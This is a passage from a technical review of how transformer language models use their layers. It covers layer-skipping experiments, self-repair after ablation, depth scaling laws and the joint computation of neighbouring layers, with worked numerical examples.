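For the third stage, the researchers trained probes to predict from 32 such neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons that raise scores predicted this better than any single neuron did, which is consistent with many neurons contributing to a prediction. For the fourth stage, they ran blocks of layers twice and found that repeating blocks in the later half of the model made the final prediction more certain.

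The stages describe what kind of work happens at what depth, but not how many layers share a given function. One middle layer could recall a fact alone, or six could do it together. Either would count as feature engineering. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

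In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that some tokens need more layers than others. Predictions read from early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. When the answer to a factual question is several tokens long, the first token needs more layers than the rest. This may be because the model has to recall the fact to produce the first token, while the other tokens mostly complete a name it has already begun.

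### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

A deep model could use its extra layers to combine intermediate results into more complex ones, or to do a shallower model's work in smaller steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for evidence of each, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their experiments used ten maths word problems.

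They first measured the length of each layer's write relative to that of the residual stream, $\lVert a+m\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The architecture may explain part of the fall. The stream grows as layers add to it, but normalisation keeps each layer's input at a constant size, so later layers need larger weights to make the same relative change. The direction of the writes also changed around the middle. They pointed partly against the stream through much of the first half, which suggests that layers were removing information, and mostly reinforced the stream in the second half.

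The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the write of each later layer changed. If $c_l$ is the normal write of layer $l$ and $\bar c_l$ its write after the skip, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert c_l-\bar c_l\rVert}{\lVert c_l\rVert}.$$

They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that rarely used connections would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' writes considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's predictions about as strongly. The late layers therefore seem to make important contributions that depend little on one another, as in parallel distribution.

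In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those positions, except for a few layers near the top. Later tokens evidently use little of what most of these layers compute at earlier positions. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the current token and doesn't compute results for reuse.

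"Refining" may understate what the later layers do. In the arithmetic circuit of Llama 3 8B, neurons in the second half of the model each add a little to the score of the right answer. Such layers compute the answer, but they could look like refinement in these tests because they could have little effect on future tokens and on one another.

### The search for deeper composition

If models solve a problem in successive steps, problems with more steps should make more use of later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

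$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at future tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. It did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of recalls that a factual question required. The team used 20 examples for each level of difficulty and each number of recalls.

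They also replaced the state of a single token at a single layer with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the model that token still mattered. If the model carried out a calculation one step after another across its layers, the numbers for later steps should matter until deeper layers. In Llama, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all after that.

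This is good evidence that harder problems do not shift the work as a whole into deeper layers, but weaker evidence against short chains of steps that depend on each other. In the two-hop questions that Biran and colleagues studied, both recalls usually happened in roughly the first half of the model, so a second recall may not raise the depth score much. The score also averages over everything a layer does for later tokens, and one extra recall may be a small part of that.

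The result also does not show that transformers cannot use more depth for longer problems. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of problem made little difference to how it used depth.

Their last test compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's residual stream from the shallower model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to be largely a stretched version of the shallower one. If it had first done everything the shallower model does and then something new, its last 20 layers should have been hard to predict. But this is a single pair of models, and a new computation that occupied only a few directions of the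 residual stream would barely affect the prediction error.

The halfway transition is common but not universal. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and the model combined information from across the text only from about layer 40 onwards.

### Effective depth and model size

Effective depth is the number of layers whose output later computation measurably builds on. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, asked whether it grows with model size, using Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated it in three ways, each of which looks for the layer where the model goes over from building features to refining its prediction. The first is where writes begin to reinforce the residual stream instead of opposing it. The second is where the logit-lens prediction has come halfway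 to the final one, measured from its greatest distance, and the third is where the top five tokens of the two predictions begin to overlap substantially. For the instruction-tuned models on maths word problems, the transition came at the following fractions of total depth:

| Parameters | Layers | Writes reinforce the stream | Prediction halfway | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
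| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the first measure, the fraction of effective layers is roughly constant across model sizes, so a deeper model has more effective layers but also more layers that only refine. By the other two measures, the fraction rises slightly with size. Training models to write out long chains of reasoning did not increase their effective depth, which suggests that they reason better because they write more, not because they do more computation per token. Effective depth also did not change consistently with task difficulty.

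The measures differ by up to 27 percentage points for the same model, and none directly tests whether a later layer uses an earlier one's output. They can also be erratic. For one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the second measure put the transition at 7% of depth on one set of maths problems and at 89% on another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this. Establishing how a model's loss depends on its number of layers requires models trained for that purpose.

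*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) found that late layers also mostly refine the prediction in seven families of protein models, though less clearly in one of them, ESM3.

### When later layers compensate

Ablations by McGrath and colleagues showed that later layers can partly compensate when an earlier layer is removed. Researchers call this self-repair, and it is the main reason a small effect from deleting a layer is weak evidence about what that layer does.

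Suppose again that layer 12 recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and that it adds 6 to the score of "Paris". Layer 20 could compensate for its deletion in two quite different ways:

| | Layer 12 adds | Layer 20 adds | Score of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Backup, layer 12 deleted | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Counterweight, intact model | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Counterweight, layer 12 deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

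The score falls by 2 in both cases, although layer 12 had contributed 6. If layer 20 is a backup, the function is redundant, because layer 20 can also supply the answer. A counterweight cannot supply it. In that case layer 20 had only been lowering the score, and it stopped once layer 12's contribution was gone. A researcher who compares the 6 with the 2 will conclude in both cases that the model can largely replace layer 12, which is wrong in the second case because the function is localised there.

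McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response when they ablated each layer of their 32-layer model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. When they ablated an early layer, much of the response came from other attention sublayers that increased their contributions. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that had been lowering the score of the most likely token and now lowered it less. The apparent redundancy in the upper layers may therefore come more from this reduced suppression than from other layers taking over the ablated layer's function.

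Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text and for single attention heads. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's score after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it costs only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

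Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens the score rose after the ablation. No fixed correction can turn a measured drop into the head's true contribution, because the amount of repair varies so much. Rushing and Nanda think that circuit studies can still find the most important components, because these stand out enough that partial repair does not hide them. Components near the borderline are more likely to be missed.

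### How much is due to normalisation

Some self-repair needs no response from any later component. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Heads tend to write in directions that the vector already points in, so removing a head usually makes it shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that is left. If nothing else changes,

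$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in length makes up for 0.19 of the missing 0.5.

The clearest evidence that normalisation contributes to self-repair comes from the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and MLP run in parallel. Only normalisation follows a head in that layer, yet Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair. Across many layers, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this figure as rough because it depends on how one averages very noisy ratios. The choice of ablation also matters. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with zero always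 shortened the vector being normalised, while replacing it with output from unrelated text shortened the vector 91% of the time. They therefore advise against zero ablation, or suggest holding the normalisation fixed.

Lad and colleagues deleted layers by zero ablation, but repair by the final normalisation cannot explain why so many top predictions survived. The normalisation multiplies all the scores by essentially the same factor. This can make a deletion look milder when researchers measure the correct token's score, but it doesn't change which token ranks first.

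Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the share of normalisation much lower, at no more than 4.5% of the responses they examined. The two estimates are hard to compare because Ahmad and colleagues disturbed one or two neurons instead of a whole head. In most of their tests, they also moved each neuron between values it takes on real prompts, which probably changes the length of the vector much less.

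### Backups or counterweights

The compensation that normalisation doesn't explain could come from either source. As an example of erasure, Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds $x$ to a score and a later one that subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the first changes the score by only $0.3x$, because the subtraction disappears too. They traced much of the self-repair by MLPs to a few neurons that behave like this. The neurons varied with the prompt, and for one head no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the tokens.

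Whole layers oppose each other in a similar way in unmodified models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the writes of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly against the layer just before it, mainly in the first two-thirds of the model. When the researchers doubled the earlier write in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing write, compensating for it. Deleting a layer in these models therefore also removes the next layer's correction of it, so the net damage understates how much the deleted layer wrote.

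Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next layer, with more context from attention, filters out the wrong ones. They have not tested this idea. If it is right, the two layers form a serial mechanism, even though deleting the first might do little harm.

There is also evidence for real backups. In a task where GPT-2 small has to repeat the right one of two names, some later heads copy the name only after researchers ablate the heads that normally do it. Rushing and Nanda found that these backup heads also begin copying when they receive the residual stream that the usual heads read. One explanation is the *iterative inference* hypothesis, in which the current state is a draft of the prediction and each layer corrects what is still wrong with it. If an earlier head has not made a correction, the signal that it is needed remains for a later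 head to use. However, heads that do basic work, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups, and some circuits rely on specialised components that other layers cannot easily replace.

A single deletion cannot show whether a later component switches on when something is missing or always responds in proportion to what it receives. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the disturbance gradually. Four models judged statements true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In each model, the researchers first found one or two neurons that carry 53 to 57% of the difference in score between the right and wrong verdicts. In Llama 3 8B it was a single neuron in layer 18, a striking degree of localisation for half of a function. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal value ($\lambda=1$), through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda=0$),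 to the value they have for the partner statement ($\lambda=-1$), and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. The contributions followed straight lines quite closely:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component that switched on only below some threshold would have produced a bend. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. For 52 of these it was negative, so the component supported the verdict more as the signal from the earlier neurons weakened. This proportion may not be typical, because the researchers chose components that write words related to truth and falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs because deleting the earlier neurons reduces an opposition that was already present, rather than because it activates a backup.

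Judging whether a function is redundant requires the value of "own" as well as the straight line. "Own" is what the component contributes when the earlier neurons carry no information about the answer. If it is zero or negative, the component has only stopped opposing them. If it is positive, the component gets part of the answer by another route and can partly replace them, even though it never switched on. A later layer may restore the score without replacing everything the deleted layer did. McGrath and colleagues point out that the deleted layer may also have written features for other layers to use, and that checking whether those features return requires ablating several layers at once.

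## Scaling with depth and models trained under control

Deleting layers shows how a trained model uses its depth. Researchers can also train models with different numbers of layers and compare their loss, the average penalty for giving the right next token a low probability. How fast the loss falls with depth is some evidence of how computation is divided among the layers. This evidence is easier to interpret in small models trained on artificial tasks, because researchers know what the task requires.

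### Three accounts of extra layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three accounts of what additional layers do.

In *compositional assembly*, a form of serial distribution, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before, and a deeper model adds more levels of abstraction. Layer 5 should do much the same in a 12-layer model as in a 36-layer one, because both have to build the lower levels first.

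In *procedural assembly*, each layer moves the vector at each position one step along a smooth path from input to output. This is also serial, but the steps are similar to one another. Adding layers makes the steps smaller, so the model follows the path more closely.

*Ensemble averaging* is a form of parallel distribution in which many layers estimate the same thing, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel in the sum.

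The last two accounts predict different rates of improvement. In a model with $\ell$ layers, each step along a smooth path is about $1/\ell$ long. The right direction changes during the step by an amount also proportional to $1/\ell$, so each layer has an error of about $1/\ell^2$. If the errors are independent, $\ell$ of them add up to only $\sqrt{\ell}$ times a single one, which gives a total error of about $\ell^{-3/2}$. Close to the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as $1/\ell^3$. With averaging, each layer contributes an error of about $1/\ell$, so the total is about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ and the loss falls as $1/\ell$. Doubling the depth would cut the depth-related part of the loss to an eighth in the first case and to a half in the second.

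| | Compositional assembly | Smooth path | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple inputs | Stop changing early | Change throughout | Change throughout |
| Change per layer in a deeper model | Same in the shared early layers | Smaller | Smaller |
| Neighbouring writes | No fixed relation | Similar directions | Weakly related |
| Depth-related loss | Depends on the data | $1/\ell^3$ | $1/\ell$ |

### Evidence from Pythia and Chinchilla

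Liu and colleagues first measured the angle between the residual-stream vectors before and after each layer, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the vector by almost 90 degrees, and the middle layers turned it much less. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers turned the vector by roughly equal angles, about 26 degrees per layer in the idealised pattern that the researchers used for comparison. The vectors for the other 0.4% hardly changed in the middle layers, and the tokens that the researchers checked from this group were the first in their documents. These results show no sizeable group of easy tokens that the model finished processing early.

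In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers each turned the vector less, and the average angle was roughly proportional to one over the model's depth. This counts against the version of compositional assembly in which a deeper model repeats the layers of a shallower one and then adds new ones. But the angle measures only how much a layer changes the vector, so two layers that each turn it by 26 degrees might do different things, such as recalling a fact and closing a bracket.

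The writes of neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path. This is less clearly evidence for averaging, because layers that estimate the same thing should share part of their writes, and layers with unrelated functions would also produce weakly correlated writes.

The evidence on loss comes from Chinchilla, a family of models of many sizes that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

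$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{\ell^{p}} + \frac{b}{m^{q}} + \frac{c}{D^{r}}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, $\ell$ is again the number of layers, $m$ is the width of the residual stream and $D$ is the amount of training data. The fit used the 203 data points left after removing the 40 with the highest loss. The depth exponent $p$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when the layer count excluded the first and last layers, which behave differently. Both are close to the 1 that averaging predicts and far from 3.

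The formula is a reasonable guess, not a derived law, and it has seven adjustable numbers. The wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted similar formulas to Chinchilla and Pythia with the depth exponent fixed at 1. The good fit shows only that the data are compatible with an exponent of 1. Liu and Gore call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive because the models cover a limited range of sizes.

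Their formula also implies that depth has a fairly small effect on the loss. If a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally between data, width and depth, the three terms contribute to the avoidable loss in the ratio 3:2:1, so limited depth accounts for a sixth of it. Because the loss is an average over all text, a function that matters for one token in a thousand could also sit in a single layer without visibly changing the curve.

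### A deep teacher and shallower students

Liu and colleagues trained "student" networks with between 6 and 48 layers to imitate a "teacher" network with 128 layers and random weights. They did this to see what each account looks like when the right answer is known. Every layer was an MLP that added its output to a running vector of 32 numbers.

In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its vector moved along a smooth path. The students' depth exponent was close to 1 early in training and rose to about 3 as they converged. In the other version, each teacher layer had its own random weights, so the vector moved more like a random walk, and the exponent stayed close to 1. The researchers also tried blocks of two MLPs that can follow a smooth path more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher and stayed near 1 with the irregular one.

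As in language models, each layer of the students trained on the irregular teacher changed the vector by a similar amount, these changes shrank in inverse proportion to depth, and the changes made by neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated. Liu and colleagues favour averaging because of these similarities and the Chinchilla exponent.

The exponent alone does not distinguish the two kinds of student, though. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 when the teacher gave nearly all the probability to a few answers, as often happens in language. Liu and colleagues attribute this to slow training, since the exponent was still rising when these runs stopped. If so, a language model that has not converged might also show an exponent of 1 because of slow training. The argument therefore depends more on the correlation between neighbouring writes, which differed only in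 degree between the two kinds of student. Even with the smooth teacher, neighbouring writes were far from parallel.

The irregular teacher was a serial chain of 128 different steps. If its students averaged, as Liu and colleagues believe, they approximated the whole chain in parallel instead of reproducing its steps. A model that averages may therefore still have learned a function with serial structure.

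The toy networks also have no attention. Liu and colleagues argue that this should not affect how loss scales with depth. But without attention, the networks cannot represent a function in which one layer has to fetch information from another position before the next layer can use it.

### Groups of similar layers

Liu and colleagues allow for a mixed arrangement, in which the layers form groups with different functions and averaging happens within each group. A deeper model would have larger groups, not more of them. Layers would work in parallel within each group, and the groups would act in series, as in Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall.

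Liu and colleagues repeated the Space Needle tracing experiment on Pythia-12B. They found one group of layers at the subject and a later group at the end of the prompt. Within each group, the probability of "Seattle" went up and down from layer to layer, which they interpret as noisy, redundant storage. This evidence is weak because it comes from one prompt with one sample of noise. They also restored whole residual-stream vectors, so the experiment cannot show how many layers wrote the useful part of those vectors.

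Controlled training suggests another reason why deeper models can look like stretched versions of shallower ones. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two artificial languages with a shared hidden grammar. Each sentence came from a tree with four levels of rules. Predicting the next token optimally takes seven successive steps, first up the tree from the words seen so far and then down to the next word. The researchers built a theoretical network that does one step per layer and calculated how similarly it would represent a sentence and its translation at each depth. Trained models with eight layers showed a similar pattern, with similarity peaking in the middle. In deeper models, this pattern stretched across all the layers.

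So a serial computation with a fixed number of steps can also spread over more layers in a deeper model. Smaller changes per layer are not evidence against serial steps, and neither is the close match Csordás and colleagues found between layers at the same relative depth in two Qwen models. Doshi and colleagues compared representations without intervening on them, so we can't tell from their experiment whether several layers average within one stretched step.

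There is some evidence that models use more layers on harder problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) measures difficulty by the number of relations a model has to chain together. As the chains grew longer, models relied on more layers to combine information from different tokens. The effect was strongest in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task with few constraints. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase in Llama, so the result may depend on the task, the model and how researchers measure depth.

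### Averaging over attention layers

Researchers have shown that averaging can also arise in attention. They used *in-context learning*, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, with its weights fixed. In a standard version, the prompt contains vectors $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \beta\cdot x_i$. The hidden vector $\beta$ changes with every prompt, and the model has to predict the label of a new vector.

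Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, worked out what depth contributes when attention is linear, meaning it weights tokens by their raw matching scores without a softmax. Each layer then performs a step of gradient descent, which corrects part of the remaining error. The error shrinks fastest in the directions where the examples vary most. If one step removes all the error in the direction with the most variance, a direction with a tenth of that variance keeps 90% of its error after one layer and about 35% after ten. When the examples vary in the same way in every prompt, the model can learn the right correction for each direction during training, and a single layer is enough if prompts are long. If the pattern of variation changes from prompt to prompt, depth helps even with long prompts, and the benefit follows a power law whose exponent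 depends on the data.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, asked what changes when attention uses a softmax, as it does in most language models. They compared two tasks. In the top-1 task, the prompt is long enough to contain a vector nearly identical to the new one, so the model only has to copy its label. One softmax layer solves this, so adding more does not help. Training enlarges the matching scores until the head gives almost all its weight to the best match and copies that token's label. Linear attention cannot ignore the other tokens in this way, so its loss falls only gradually with depth.

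In the top-k task, the right answer is the average label of the $k$ most similar vectors. With $k=2$, attention should give half its weight to each of the two closest tokens and none to the third. Softmax weights change smoothly with similarity, so a third token almost as close as the second gets almost as much weight, and no single layer gets the weights right for every prompt. With softmax attention, the loss fell towards a floor roughly as one over depth, whatever the pattern of variation in the data, but with linear attention it stopped falling after one or two layers.

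In the main version of the model, every layer reads the same unchanged examples, and the output is the average of the layers' predictions. Let $e_i$ be the error of layer $i$, let $A$ be the average of $e_i^2$ over layers and prompts, and let $C$ be the average product $e_ie_j$ for two different layers. $C$ measures the error that layers have in common. With $L$ now standing for the number of layers, squaring the average error gives $L$ terms that average $A$ and $L(L-1)$ terms that average $C$, so the loss is

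$$\frac{LA + L(L-1)C}{L^2} = C + \frac{A-C}{L}.$$

Suppose $C = 0.02$ and $A = 0.10$. The loss is 0.10 with one layer, 0.04 with four and 0.025 with sixteen, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 0.02. Because each layer approximates the whole function, deleting one of the sixteen and averaging the other fifteen would raise the loss only to about 0.0253.

The formula is an identity and doesn't by itself predict a $1/L$ curve. The researchers trained a new model for each depth, so $A$ and $C$ could have changed with $L$ in any way, but both $C$ and $A-C$ settled towards constants as depth grew. Peng and colleagues also compared a one-layer model with a 256-layer one on 10,240 prompts. The deep model chose tokens much better on the hard prompts, but slightly worse on the shallow model's easiest prompts. Different layers apparently make mistakes on different prompts.

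This model has no MLPs, and its layers cannot use one another's results. When Peng and colleagues let each layer also update the examples that later layers read, the top-2 task still showed signs of $1/L$ scaling. In the top-16 task, the loss reached its floor after a few layers. The models had learned to mix the labels of all the examples in one layer and to subtract roughly their average in later ones. A few serial steps could now do what had previously required averaging over many layers.

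### MLPs that choose what attention collects

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, reach a different result with a similar regression task. Here the examples are noisy, and the model has to infer the hidden vector $\theta$. Their theory limits the total number of values that attention may collect from the examples, so they compare an eight-layer model that collects one value per layer with a one-layer model that collects eight.

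To collect a number, attention averages $y\,(w\cdot x)$ over all the examples, which gives a noisy measurement of $\theta$ in the direction $w$. The deep model works in a loop:

1. An MLP reads the measurements made so far and chooses the next direction $w$.
2. Attention makes that measurement by pooling over the examples.
3. The result joins the earlier measurements, and the next layer's MLP reads them all.

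After the last layer, further MLPs turn the measurements into a prediction. Here the MLP determines what attention collects, which reverses the gating described earlier, where attention determines which MLP neurons respond. The function is serial because each choice of what to collect depends on earlier results.

Whether this helps depends on how $\theta$ varies between prompts. If $\theta$ follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, a measurement reduces the uncertainty by the same amount whatever its result. The model can then fix all its directions in advance, and a single layer does as well as eight.

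Raj and Reddy's other case is a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each of its 255 branching points corresponds to one coordinate of $\theta$. Only the eight coordinates on a single path from the root to a leaf are nonzero, and their signs show whether the path turns left or right at each point. A deep model can measure the root, use the sign to pick the next point to measure, and continue down the tree. A one-layer model's measurements can't depend on the path. It can add up all the coordinates on a level, since only one of them is nonzero, but this also adds up their noise. In the experiments, measuring the right point on the fifth level gives a signal of about 0.18 against noise of 0.10. Measuring all 16 points on that level together, with the same noise, gives a signal of only 0.04.

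Trained models behaved much as the theory predicts. With Gaussian data, neither depth nor MLPs helped. With the tree, the deep model beat both the one-layer models and the best one-layer strategy found numerically. It did worse than the simple strategy of following the branches, so training had not found the best solution.

Raj and Reddy also tested the mechanism by patching. They recorded the directions that the model's MLPs selected on examples from one leaf, then imposed them from a given layer onwards on a run with examples from another leaf. The loss rose sharply if the paths to the two leaves separated near the root and the patch began in an early layer, but it hardly changed if the leaves were close together or the patch began late. This is direct evidence that later layers depend on a selection suited to the particular prompt, which a fixed set of measurements would not require.

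The main model was purpose-built, with MLPs that directly set the attention keys, the vectors that attention compares with its queries. Depth also helped on the tree task in models with conventional linear and softmax attention, although each head could still carry only one number.

### What decides the outcome

The models of Peng and colleagues averaged across layers partly because, in the main version, no layer had access to another's results, which made a serial solution impossible. The task also left errors that differed between layers, so averaging could reduce them. The top-1 task left no such errors, and depth gave no benefit there.

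Raj and Reddy's models could always pass results on, but this made a difference only when an early result affected what was worth measuring next. The limit on communication also mattered, because a layer that could collect 255 numbers would measure every coordinate of the tree at once, and no choice would be necessary. The lower bounds on depth also depend on how much a layer can carry. An attention layer in GPT-3 brings 12,288 numbers to each position, so a real model would need to search step by step like this only for problems with far more possibilities than this tree.

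Liu and colleagues suspect that the residual stream makes averaging more likely because every layer adds to the same sum. *DepthBench* (2026) compared ten architectures and found that the benefit of extra depth varied strongly with the design of the residual connections. An exponent near 1 may therefore reflect the usual design rather than a general limit on what layers can do together. Even in models with that design, *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) reports computation that layers produce only jointly, which is hard to reconcile with averaging alone.

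## Measuring what layers compute only together

If layers only average out one another's errors, each should write much the same vector whether or not its neighbours have run. Kim and Lim (2026) tested this in *Functional Depth Is Learned* by running small groups of neighbouring layers in every possible combination. They isolated the part of a group's joint output that no smaller selection of its layers produces, and called it the *connected component*.

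### From two layers to many

Suppose layer $i$ runs before layer $j$, and let $g_i(h)$ be everything that layer $i$ writes when it reads $h$, attention and MLP together. After both layers, the residual stream is

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big).$$

Without layer $i$, layer $j$ would read $h$ and write $g_j(h)$. The connected component is the difference that layer $i$ makes to the write of layer $j$:

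$$U_{ij} = g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h).$$

It can also be found from four runs. If $F^S$ is the result of running only the layers in the set $S$ and skipping the rest, then

$$U_{ij} = F^{\{i,j\}} - F^{\{i\}} - F^{\{j\}} + F^{\varnothing}.$$

This is the double difference used earlier for a single neuron, with whole layers removed instead of inputs.

Suppose $h$ starts at 1, the first layer adds $h$, and the second adds $h^2$. With both layers, the first turns 1 into 2 and the second adds 4, which gives 6. Either layer alone gives 2, and with neither layer, $h$ stays at 1. The connected component is therefore 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3, which is the difference between the 4 that the second layer adds after the first and the 1 it would add alone.

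The connected component can be nonzero even if the second layer doesn't square its input. If both layers just add the number they read, the output is 4 with both layers, 2 with either one alone, and 1 with neither, so the component is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. A layer that only passes on what an earlier layer wrote therefore has a nonzero connected component with it, even without any gating.

With more layers, the calculation also has to remove what the smaller groups explain. For a set $T$ of layers, the formula is

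$$U_T = \sum_{S\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, F^S.$$

For three layers, this means taking the result of all three, subtracting the results of the three pairs, adding back those of the three single layers and subtracting the original input. With an input of 1, three layers that each double their input give 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1, because each layer builds on the one before. A three-layer component can also arise without such a chain. If the first two layers each add 1 regardless of their input, and the third adds the square of its input, the result is 12 − 15 + 6 − 1 = 2. The first two layers don't affect what each other adds, and their additions interact only when the third layer squares its input.

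All the terms in the formula can be regrouped into writes of the last layer in the set, computed from different inputs. Kim and Lim therefore normalise $U_T$ by dividing its length by the length of the last layer's write when all the earlier layers in the set have run. In the first example, this gives 3/4 = 0.75. The normalised component can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the write. For example, it is 2 for a layer that writes 1 when its neighbour runs and −1 when its neighbour is skipped.

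### Growth during training

Kim and Lim measured seven models with 16 to 32 layers: five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. The developers of these models released copies saved at many points in training. The measurements covered every window of two to six adjacent layers, on Wikipedia text from the WikiText-103 dataset. Seven models and five window sizes make 35 comparisons between an early copy and a late one, and the component grew in all of them. Three of the models illustrate the range:

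| Layers in the window | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, early | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-410M, late | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9B, early | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B, late | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| Amber-7B, early | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Amber-7B, late | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

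The growth factor ranged from 1.62, for pairs of layers in Pythia-1B, to 64, for windows of six layers in Pythia-6.9B. The largest factors are so high largely because the starting values were tiny. In Pythia-1.4B, the growth began after about 2.1 billion tokens of training. The late Pythia checkpoints come from step 64,000 of 143,000, so they don't show the values at the end of training.

The normalised component can grow even if the last layer has not learned to use its neighbours' results, because the calculation corrects for the size of the last layer's write but not for the sizes of the earlier ones. In the example with the square, if the first layer adds only 0.1, the second layer writes 1.21 instead of 1, and the normalised component is about 0.17. If training raised the first layer's write from 0.1 to 1, the component would grow to 0.75 without any change to the second layer.

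### Deleting the component

To find out whether the component matters for predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream just after the last layer of the window and let the rest of the model run as usual. For two layers, this leaves

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j(h),$$

as if both layers had read the same input. Each still contributes what it would have contributed alone. For comparison, they subtracted a vector of the same length in a random direction.

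They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Deleting the component did more harm than the random vector in all 35 cases. The contrast was greatest for windows of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, where deletion multiplied perplexity by 809 and the random vector multiplied it by 2.0. For windows of four in Amber-7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04. The consistency across models is impressive, but the largest factors are hard to interpret. Pythia-6.9B normally has a perplexity of 19, and 809 times that is over 15,000, so the deletion essentially broke the model.

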